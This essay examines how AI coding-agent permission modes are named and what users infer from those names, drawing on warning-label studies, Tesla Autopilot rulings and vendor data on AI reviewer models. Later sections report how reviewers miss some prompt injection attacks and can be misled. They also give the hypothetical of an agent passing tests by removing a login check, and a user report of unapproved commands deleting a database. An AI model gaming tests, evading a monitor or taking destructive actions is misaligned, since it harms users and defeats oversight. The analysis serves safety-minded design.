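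The evidence for the television result is mixed. In the overview by Gosselt and colleagues, five of nine earlier experiments found that ratings or warnings made films, games or music more attractive. Another two found this only for boys or only for one rating system, and the remaining two didn't find it.

Gosselt and colleagues suspected the materials were responsible. Most of the experiments had paired a short description with a very prominent label, so participants had little else to judge by. In one experiment with real album covers and normal-sized stickers, the stickers made the albums less attractive.

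They therefore showed 657 Dutch pupils the covers of real DVDs and games, with age ratings and content symbols at their normal size. On a ten-point scale, pupils rated the products' attractiveness at an average of 6.00 without an age rating, 6.02 when they were old enough for the product and 6.01 when they were too young. Symbols for violence, sex and bad language made the products slightly less attractive to pupils aged 9 to 11 and made no significant difference to those aged 13 to 15. Even the 270 pupils who scored higher on both reactance and thrill-seeking didn't prefer the products with warnings.

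A developer who comes across `--dangerously-skip-permissions` in a list of options is more like the participants in the earlier experiments, because the alarming word is much of what she knows about the mode, while a developer who has watched a colleague use it for months is more like the Dutch pupils.

Age may matter too. A 2003 meta-analysis by Bushman and Joanne Cantor, also described by Gosselt and colleagues, found that warnings attracted people aged about 8 to 22 and became less attractive after that. The average effect was small among males (0.25) and practically zero among females (0.003). Most professional developers are older than 22, so the effect may be weaker for them. However, it may not disappear in adults, since Bushman found it again in 2006 among 900 people aged 9 to 77.

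Research on health warnings in which people choose a product, instead of rating their interest in it, gives a clearer answer. *Impact of health warning labels on selection and consumption* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2020) combined twelve comparisons with a total of 12,635 participants. People were 26% less likely to choose a food or drink with a health warning than the same product without one. For warnings without a picture, the reduction was 21%.

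These results apply only partly to a flag. The labels named consequences such as diabetes and tooth decay, while "dangerously" names none. Participants also saw the label only once, in a laboratory or online, and some of their choices were hypothetical. Still, if warnings usually attracted more people than they deterred, the labels would have made people more likely, on average, to choose the product.

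Exceptions occur outside the laboratory. In *Evaluating source credibility effects in health labelling using vending machines*, a health label from a highly credible source increased sales from hospital vending machines, but only card sales at the emergency department machine. The researchers consider reactance as one of three possible explanations and add that people may have been irritated after a long wait for treatment.

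Trigger warnings, which tell people that distressing material is coming, are closer to "dangerously" because they are often short and vague. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) found that the warnings either made no difference to whether people engaged with the material or, in specific circumstances, increased engagement.

A later study had 261 people aged 17 to 25 keep a diary for a week of the trigger warnings they saw. Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) reports that nearly 90% of those who saw a warning looked at the material anyway and gave curiosity as their reason. Bridgland, who led the study, calls this a "forbidden fruit" effect. But the diaries covered only material with warnings, so they can't show how many people would have looked without a warning.

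Curiosity is different from reactance and signalling. A vague warning makes people wonder what is behind it, and "dangerously" could have the same effect on someone who has never used the mode. Curiosity might explain why they try the flag once, but it is a poor explanation for daily use after they know what the flag does.

### What enthusiasts do with the name

The evidence that developers treat the warning as a badge is anecdotal, and nearly all of it comes from people who like these tools. In October 2025, Willison spoke at Claude Code Anonymous, an unofficial meetup in San Francisco. The audience cheered his slide on why people should always use `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, but not his slide on why they should never use it. He also called "YOLO mode" the flag's "better name," and ended by telling the audience to "live dangerously" but to do so in a sandbox.

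The audience were Claude Code enthusiasts at a Claude Code event, and many were probably cheering for work they had finished without interruptions, although signalling also predicts that a room would cheer for a dangerous option. Willison might have got the same cheer for a flag called `--no-prompts`. His reasons for using the mode were practical. In the previous 48 hours he had used it for three "side quests," his term for projects he wanted to try but that weren't a priority.

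George3d6's *Rename dangerouslySetInnerHTML to bravelySetInnerHTML*, a proposal to rename a React property, was a joke about this kind of pride. George3d6 argued that the new name would give programmers "a feeling of heroism," and then a sense of achievement as time passed without any "(detected)" malicious scripts. George3d6 had made the changes with a script written by a language model and, "in the spirit" of the proposal, hadn't read or tested it. Someone replied "brave," and a React developer politely declined the change.

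The joke describes signalling well, including the detail that nothing is known to have gone wrong. It relies on readers recognizing the attitude, but it isn't evidence of how many programmers share it.

Some developers put the bold name where they will see it. In *YOLO Mode*, Royal recommends the alias `claude-yolo` for the long flag. Convenience could explain this, since the alias saves a lot of typing, but the popular alias `clauded` is four characters shorter. That suggests `claude-yolo` has some other appeal, perhaps the joke, or just that it is easier to remember and harder to confuse with `claude`.

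Royal calls the flag's official name "perfect" because nobody can miss the word "dangerously," which makes using the flag a conscious choice. Royal advises readers to respect the danger and then, when the time is right, to "use it anyway," and ends the post with "YOLO." Despite the swagger, Royal also recommends containers and version control.

Codeep shows the word "YOLO" in its status bar while confirmations are off, and its release notes call this the "YOLO badge." Programmers use "badge" for any small label on a screen, so the phrase doesn't prove that anyone meant it as an award. The label usefully reminds the user that confirmations are off. On Omarchy, a system with changeable color themes, Codeep matches the label's color to the user's theme instead of using a fixed warning color.

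GitHub gives out a badge called YOLO, one of several small awards that appear on a user's profile (GitHub, 2022). *How to obtain the YOLO achievement on GitHub* (darellanodev, 2025) describes earning it by submitting a change to a project, naming a friend as its reviewer and merging the change without waiting for the review. darellanodev skipped the check in order to show publicly that they had, but did so with two small commits in their own repository. The example shows that people may want a badge for boldness without taking much of a risk.

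"YOLO" may be losing its daring image, and will lose it entirely if it becomes the standard name for the mode. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, uses it as an ordinary technical term and recommends that developer tools have three modes called PLAN, DEFAULT and YOLO. It also advises vendors to keep some protection in place in YOLO mode. The agent Hermes, for instance, has twelve strict rules that still apply under `--yolo`. It also reads the flag only once, when the program loads, so planted text can't switch the mode on later.

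### Is the flag "the only safe mode"?

Fisher, an engineer at the software company Granola, distrusts prompts because people soon approve them out of habit. He looks instead at how companies guard against employees' mistakes. A new employee called Bob can write and run any script without approval. Bob has his own accounts, and each service checks whether his account may do what the script requests, no matter how many requests it has already allowed.

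Fisher wants agents to have the same arrangement, with credentials that allow only what they need. He compares Bob, who runs Claude Code with prompts, to Alice, who runs it with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Fisher worries more about Bob, whose discomfort with the flag suggests that his machine holds credentials he doesn't trust Claude with. Sooner or later Bob will approve something he shouldn't. Fisher argues that the flag is safer because it "forces" the user to limit what the agent can reach.

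The first half of this argument is strong. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and an agent can't delete a database with a credential that doesn't allow it, no matter how tired the user is.

"Forces" is much too strong, because Claude Code will start in the unsupervised mode on a laptop full of credentials once the user has accepted the first-time warning. Fisher also leaves out a third colleague, who limits the agent's credentials and keeps the prompts. She has all of Alice's protection, and the prompts occasionally help her catch a mistake. Fisher could reply that people who rely on prompts never get around to limiting credentials, which is plausible, but he gives no data for it. Limited credentials also wouldn't stop an agent from deleting files on the user's own disk.

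Alice may also be safe because she had already set up a container, and that was why she turned the prompts off. Most programmers in a survey by Salerno and colleagues were more willing to give an agent permission in an isolated environment. That is at least as consistent with careful people isolating the agent before using the flag as it is with the flag making people careful.

Some evidence suggests that isolation isn't yet a habit. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents. He found that 38.2% ran their agents in a sandbox and 51.5% had never used one. Among those who didn't use one, 60% had never considered it. Prasakis, who built his own sandbox, recruited people through professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich and his university, and he treats the results as anecdotal.

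The survey doesn't show which respondents ran without prompts. If 17 of the 68 did, all 17 might be among the 26 people with a sandbox, as Fisher would expect, or none might be.

Fisher's claim also fits poorly with the behavior of people who know the risks well. A January 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about advanced AI, is titled *--dangerously-skip-permissions*. The writer noticed that people focused on AI safety often let coding agents run "completely unrestricted," and thought this set a bad standard. This group should have been the most likely to isolate its agents if the flag or its name forced anyone to do so.

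The post answers three excuses. One is that nothing terrible has happened yet. The writer replies that models keep improving while users' habits stay the same. People who accept a small chance of losing their files should make that decision explicitly, so that they notice when the possible losses grow. Another excuse is that the benefits outweigh the risks. The writer agrees that the benefits are large but says they are easier to see than the risks, so it is better to limit the possible damage first and then work as fast as one likes within those limits.

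The last, more fatalistic excuse is that one user's settings won't stop a future system powerful enough to take over, and a weaker one won't cause a catastrophe. The writer replies that agents can run malicious code and steal information or money long before they are that powerful.

None of the three excuses is about looking bold, although people who enjoy looking bold might not admit it. The writer doesn't say how many people this applies to, and the commenters' habits vary. One runs Claude Code with the flag inside a container that holds only what the agent needs. Another keeps the prompts but approves about a hundred an hour without looking closely, almost exactly like Fisher's Bob. A third built a tool that accepts prompts automatically but lets the user choose which ones still need an answer.

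Two of Royal's recommendations show how someone can take the warning seriously and still not isolate the agent. Besides `claude-yolo`, Royal suggests an alias called `claude-sandbox`, which moves to a folder named "sandbox" and starts Claude Code with the same flag. Changing folders doesn't confine the agent, which can still reach anything the user's account can. Yolobox, which Prasakis lists among the available sandboxes, does run agents in a container despite its reckless name.

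A randomized test of two names could also show whether the name prompts isolation, but the vendor would have to count people as well as compare percentages. The table uses invented numbers for two groups of 1,000 users, one shown a calm name and the other an alarming one.

| Name and its effect | Use the mode in a container | Use it outside one | Share in a container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm name | 100 | 150 | 40% |
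| Alarming name deters careless users | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Alarming name prompts isolation | 125 | 125 | 50% |
| Alarming name attracts bold users | 100 | 200 | 33% |

The share of users with a container rises to 50% whether the name scares off careless users or persuades some of them to set one up. The number of people using containers grows only in the second case, and under Fisher's argument the name deserves credit only if that number grows.

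### Telling a badge from convenience

Developers type the same command whether they use the mode to save time or to look bold, but the two groups should behave differently when something else changes.

| Change | If the mode is mainly convenient | If the mode is a badge |
|---|---|---|
| The product gets a reviewed mode that rarely interrupts | Most users switch | Many keep the unsupervised mode |
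| The vendor gives the mode a dull name | Use stays about the same | Use falls, or users keep the old name alive |
| Colleagues can see which mode is on | Little changes | Use rises where colleagues admire the mode |
| Nearly everyone starts using the mode | Little changes | The mode loses its appeal |

Claude Code has already made the first change, so a newer figure for the share of sessions that start unsupervised would help. A steep fall would suggest that most users had only wanted fewer prompts. But the remaining users wouldn't all be showing off. Some would be working in containers, where they might see no need for a reviewer, and others would be tired of the reviewer blocking what they wanted done.

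Cursor's renaming is a weak example of the second change. Users kept asking for "YOLO mode" after Cursor removed the name from the menu, but most of those in the forum threads were trying to find a setting they had read about. Anyone who liked the old name itself could have made an alias or a joke about it.

To separate signalling from reactance, a researcher could also give users a questionnaire like Bushman and Stack's and randomly vary whether teammates can see which mode they use. If people who hate being told what to do favor the unsupervised mode even when nobody can see their choice, reactance is the better explanation. If use rises mainly when teammates can see it, signalling is the better explanation. If neither questionnaire scores nor visibility makes a difference, users probably just want to stop answering prompts.

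## Do reassuring names mislead?

A calm name can cause the opposite mistake from an alarming one. If a risky mode sounds routine or expert, people may turn it on without learning what it does, or trust it with more than it can handle. Researchers appear not to have tested this with coding agents, but they have tested it with cars.

### What drivers think "Autopilot" allows

Many new cars can stay in their lane and keep a set speed and distance from the car ahead. On the industry's scale from 0 to 5, this is Level 2 automation, and the driver still has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Carmakers give these systems their own names, such as Tesla's "Autopilot."

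Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, tested five names for driver-assistance systems in a telephone survey of 2,005 US drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS): Tesla's "Autopilot," Cadillac's "Super Cruise," BMW's "Driving Assistant Plus," Nissan's "ProPilot Assist" and "Traffic Jam Assist," which Audi and Acura used. Each driver answered questions about two names picked at random, so about 800 people judged each one. Drivers heard only the names, without the brands or any description of the systems.

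IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot," compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Respondents were also much more likely to think it safe to look at scenery, read a book, text or talk on a cellphone with "Autopilot" than with the other systems. Six percent thought a nap would be safe with "Autopilot," compared with 3% for the other systems.

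Drivers heard randomly assigned names, so the names must explain the difference. But the survey can't separate the effect of the word "autopilot"'s meaning from the effect of its reputation, since some drivers had probably already heard of Tesla's system and nearly everyone knows that airplanes have autopilots.

Drivers also made mistakes with the modest names. Up to a third thought they could let go of the wheel with a system called "Assist" or "Assistant." Their answers also matched the real systems poorly. Super Cruise was the only system that watched the driver's eyes instead of warning drivers who took their hands off the wheel, yet no more than a third thought they could let go with a system of that name.

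These were guesses by people who mostly had never driven such a car. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety studied people on the road in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020). Researchers gave 90 drivers a short training course on a Cadillac with Super Cruise, using one of two invented names for the system. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that stressed what the system could do and how convenient it was. The other half learned about "DriveAssist" from materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both versions were accurate and included the important safety information.

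Drivers in the AutonoDrive group were more likely to believe, contrary to their training materials, that the car would react to a construction worker standing in the road. During a highway drive of about 31 miles with a researcher beside them, they kept their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals for longer. They were also more likely to take at least five seconds to respond when the system unexpectedly handed back control. Many of the differences in belief persisted after the drive, and some grew.

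In the highway experiment, the researchers changed the name and the emphasis of the training together, so the name may have contributed little to how people drove. Teoh's survey varied only the name, but it measured opinions rather than driving. Together, the two studies make it plausible that a flattering name leads to careless driving, but they don't show how much of the carelessness comes from the name.

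### California's case against Tesla

In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of false advertising over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability." It also objected to a sentence in Tesla's marketing about trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat." The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023) reports that Tesla said the DMV had known about both names for years and had implicitly approved them, and that the case violated Tesla's right to free speech.

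An administrative judge heard the case in July 2025 and sided with the DMV. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the judge accusing Tesla of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers." The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars for 30 days. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced a milder penalty in December 2025. The manufacturing suspension was put permanently on hold, and Tesla got 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before the DMV would suspend its license to sell.

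Tesla complied, and California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed in February that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that later in the year Tesla also changed a name in Europe, where it was seeking approval for its more advanced system.

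| Old name | What Tesla did | Where | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Full Self-Driving Capability" | Changed it to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" | United States | After the DMV's accusations of November 2023 |
| "Autopilot" | Stopped using it in marketing | California | Within the DMV's 60-day limit, by February 2026 |
| "Full Self-Driving" | Changed it to "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its websites | Europe | While seeking regulators' approval, by October 2026 |

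Adding "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving" did not fully correct the impression that the car drives itself. When Dutch regulators approved the system in April 2026, they still felt the need to state that a car with "FSD Supervised is not self-driving."

Tesla sued the California DMV in February 2026 to reverse the ruling. It argued that the agency had "wrongfully and baselessly" labeled it a false advertiser, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

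In a separate case, California buyers accuse Tesla of misleading them about whether their cars had the hardware for full self-driving. In October 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that they couldn't sue as a group, because there were too many questions about what each buyer had seen before paying. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) notes that the court didn't decide whether the claims were false.

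### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

A driver who trusts a system too much can die or kill someone within seconds. A developer who makes the same mistake usually loses files, passwords or time, and can sometimes restore a backup. Being misled therefore does a developer less harm, which also gives the developer less reason to be careful.

Many users of coding agents are programmers, who know what a permission is and are used to reading documentation. This may protect them from the most basic misunderstandings, though Vaughan, who writes regularly about Codex, described `--full-auto` as turning off the sandbox when the flag left it on. Beginners also use these products, and they know less that would help them correct a mistaken first impression.

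The most important difference between cars and coding agents is what the user is supposed to do. "Autopilot" was misleading in a car because drivers had to keep watching the road. A developer may be free to leave while a coding agent works, so a name that suggests she can may be accurate. She would be mistaken, though, to assume that something else is limiting what the agent does while she is away.

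### Copilot CLI's "recommended" permissions

In Copilot CLI's autopilot mode, the agent keeps working without waiting for the user to reply. When GitHub (2026) announced the program's general release, it promised that the agent would run commands in this mode "without stopping for approval." The agent could keep that promise either by going ahead without approval or by giving up whenever it would otherwise have to ask.

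Users who enter autopilot mode without having granted all permissions see a menu that lets them choose between full and limited permissions. An unofficial copy of GitHub's guide to the mode lists the options as "Enable all permissions (recommended)," "Continue with limited permissions" and "Cancel (Esc)." Copilot Academy's *Lab*, a training exercise, tells learners to pick the first option and gives the same label for it. GitHub's *Delegating tasks to Copilot*, on its own site, doesn't show the menu but tells users to "allow full permissions" if they see it.

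| Setting | What Copilot CLI does when an action needs approval |
|---|---|
| Standard mode | Asks the user |
| Autopilot with limited permissions | Refuses the action |
| Autopilot with all permissions | Goes ahead |
| Autopilot with the local sandbox on | Does what it can inside the sandbox and refuses anything that has to leave it |

The word "autopilot" therefore covers both a setting stricter than the standard one and an unsupervised mode equivalent to `--allow-all`. There is already some confusion about this. In March, abhirockzz (2026) called the difference between autopilot and `--allow-all` "a common question" in *Autopilot vs --allow-all in GitHub Copilot CLI*, and answered that autopilot skips permission prompts and clarifying questions and keeps going. This summary is handy, but a reader could easily miss that without full permissions the agent refuses actions instead of performing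 them.

GitHub justifies the recommendation by saying that users get the best results with all permissions on. This is plausible, since an agent with limited permissions that is fixing the failing tests in auth.ts might be unable to run `npm test` to check its fix.

"Recommended" in a menu could mean that a choice is effective, safe or merely popular. In the guide, GitHub warns that full permissions let the agent alter and delete files, and suggests considering a sandbox first. The menu omits the sandbox, which might let the agent finish the job with much less risk. Anthropic and OpenAI advise using their equivalent modes only in isolation, but GitHub's menu recommends full permissions without that condition.

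In Copilot Academy's exercise, a learner who has a plan she likes selects "Accept plan and build on autopilot (recommended)" and then "Enable all permissions (recommended)." She goes from discussing a plan to running an agent unsupervised just by accepting two recommendations. She has read the plan, but planted text or a mistaken command can take the agent outside it.

The mode also stays on by default after the task is done, so the user's next request runs the same way. GitHub describes a cap on steps as one of the mode's safety benefits, but GitHub's *Command-line commands* lists the default as unlimited. Each extra step uses credits the user pays for.

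### What "auto," "autopilot" and "turbo" promise

The three words differ in how much they promise and in what a user is likely to overlook.

| Word | What it suggests | What the mode does | What a user could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Auto" in Claude Code and Antigravity | Something happens without the user | A second model or agent checks the riskier actions | That there is a reviewer, and that it can be wrong |
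| "Autopilot" in Copilot CLI | A skilled machine steers | The agent works through the steps until it considers the task finished | That permissions are a separate choice |
| "Turbo" in Antigravity | The same work, faster | The agent runs without prompts or a sandbox | That both safeguards are gone |

"Turbo" is the most misleading of the three. An agent in this mode does save time, because it doesn't wait for answers, but a user who wants speed has no reason to suspect that the mode also turns off the sandbox. "Autopilot" is less inaccurate, since the agent does carry on by itself. But the word comes from aviation, where trained pilots supervise a device that does a narrow job reliably, while a language model editing a program does a much wider job and is much less predictable.

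"Auto" implies so little that it can hardly be false, but vendors use it for unrelated things. In Copilot CLI, setting the model to `auto` lets the program choose the language model. Cursor also has an "Auto" model setting, so a Cursor user can have both "Auto" and "Auto-review" on, though only "Auto-review" affects which commands run.

### Do reviewed modes live up to their names?

A calm name isn't misleading if the mode is fairly safe. Claude Code's auto mode and the Auto-review modes in Codex and Cursor all have a second model that can block a dangerous command, so calling any of them "dangerous" would exaggerate its risk compared with a mode that has no checks.

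OpenAI has published the most detail on what its reviewer does. In Codex, the sandbox confines most commands, and the reviewer checks only the agent's requests to do something outside it. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, 720 reached the reviewer, which approved 713. After four of the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

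Most requests are harmless, so a better test of the reviewer is how many bad ones it stops. Trębacz and colleagues tested it on two main kinds of artificial cases. It refused 90.3% of the harmful actions that overeager agents were about to take, such as weakening security or making an irreversible change, and 99.3% of the prompt injection attacks that tried to run an attacker's code or send data out. The refusal rate for attacks fell to 90.2% when the researchers included those that deleted or tampered with data, though they often agreed with the reviewer that the missed cases weren't serious.

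Even a reviewer this good lets some harm through when many people rely on it. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a month and 72,000 of them reach the reviewer, the same proportion as in OpenAI's snapshot. Suppose also, for illustration, that one in a thousand of those requests is dangerous. A reviewer that catches 90.3% of dangerous requests would stop about 65 of the 72 and approve about seven.

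Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security." Their testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. The reviewer also can't catch an agent that hides its intentions behind a harmless-looking request or does damage inside the sandbox.

Anthropic describes similar weaknesses in Claude Code's auto mode. The reviewer may allow a risky action when the user's intent is unclear, or when it lacks the information about the user's systems needed to recognize the danger. For example, when a user asks for "the old test data" to be cleared away, the reviewer may let the agent delete a database that has "test" in its name but that the user knows is in use. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the reviewer missed 11% of the dangerous commands, far fewer than the testers did.

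"Auto-review" is the better of the two names because it at least indicates that something reviews the agent's work, but it could mislead people about how much is reviewed. In OpenAI's snapshot, 92.8% of the actions never reached the reviewer. Programmers also use "review" to mean a colleague checking that a code change is correct and safe, which this reviewer does not do. If an agent made the tests in auth.ts pass by removing the login check, Codex's reviewer normally wouldn't see the edit, because it happens inside the project folder. Claude Code's reviewer normally skips such edits too. A developer who thought "Auto-review" had replaced code review might release the change without reading it.

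### The pre-checked box in Cursor

In the summer of 2026, Cursor users who had chosen the stricter "Allowlist" mode complained about Auto-review. In Allowlist mode, Cursor runs the commands on the user's list and asks about the rest. But an "Enable Auto-review" box was ticked by default, so clicking "Run" to approve one command also switched these users to Auto-review.

The user who started the thread *Run mode not respected* demonstrated this by asking Cursor to search for exposed passwords and send each one to a website. After the first approval, Cursor began running commands without asking. According to the reply, the box was "an intentional nudge" toward the new mode, and Auto-review automatically approves only low-risk commands and sends unknown or risky ones through further checks, so the agent wouldn't be free to send passwords to arbitrary websites.

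In *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a second user, who always used Allowlist, reported that Cursor had started running commands without approval at the end of June and that one of them had led to the deletion of a database. The user had since changed the setting back at least ten times without knowing why it kept reverting. The explanation in the thread was that pressing Enter to approve a command while the checkbox was ticked had the same effect as clicking "Run."

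The thread shows that a person who tried to watch commands closely repeatedly lost that control without noticing. It doesn't include the command that deleted the database, so it can't show whether the reviewer saw and approved it. Another participant couldn't find the checkbox, so the checkbox may not explain every case.

A reply from Cursor's side defended the design by arguing that Auto-review is safer for most people on Allowlist, who "simply click Run on every command without thinking of the consequences." Anthropic's results with its testers make this plausible. But people who approve everything without reading are also the least likely to notice a ticked box, so their click is poor evidence that they agreed to the change. The risk from the change falls mainly on careful users, who did choose to be asked.

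The name made the box easier to misunderstand. "Enable Auto-review" sounds as if it adds a check, but whether it does depends on which mode the user is switching from.

| Mode before | What changes when the user enables Auto-review |
|---|---|
| "Run Everything" | A second model starts checking risky actions, and commands run in a sandbox when they can |
| "Allowlist" | A second model or the sandbox takes over many decisions that the user used to make |

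The reassuring name is accurate for the first group. For the second, it describes what they gain but omits that they will no longer see many of the commands before they run. Cursor replied that users could untick the box once, after which it would remember the choice, or turn off the suggestion altogether. Users can do either only if they have noticed the box.

### What a reviewed mode should disclose

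The most useful fact to put in the name is who makes the decision. "Auto-review" leaves open whether the reviewer is a model, a fixed set of rules or a colleague, while "AI review" is shorter and makes that clear. Users also need to know what the reviewer covers and that it can fail, which would take a short description in the menu. For Codex, it could read: "A second AI model will decide whether the agent may act outside the sandbox. It doesn't check edits to your project, and it sometimes approves dangerous actions."

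Showing users a percentage would probably do more harm than good. OpenAI's 90.3% comes from artificial cases, and a user could easily read it as the chance that a session will be safe.

A checkbox that changes the mode should also describe the change relative to the user's current mode. For users on Allowlist, Cursor's checkbox could read "Stop asking me about most commands and let an AI model decide," and it should be unticked by default. The first complainant asked for a similar checkbox, off by default and with a label that makes clear it overrides the user's settings.

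Users also need to know when a safeguard stops working during a session. IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes and asked whether its lane-centering feature was working. Most untrained volunteers struggled to tell from the dashboard when it had switched off. Training helped, but even trained volunteers often couldn't explain why it had stopped. Cursor's Auto-review has a similar problem because it runs commands in a sandbox only when one is available. Otherwise, the second model may be the only check left on a command, but the mode is still called "Auto-review." The on-screen label could then change to "AI review, no sandbox," with the reason beside it.
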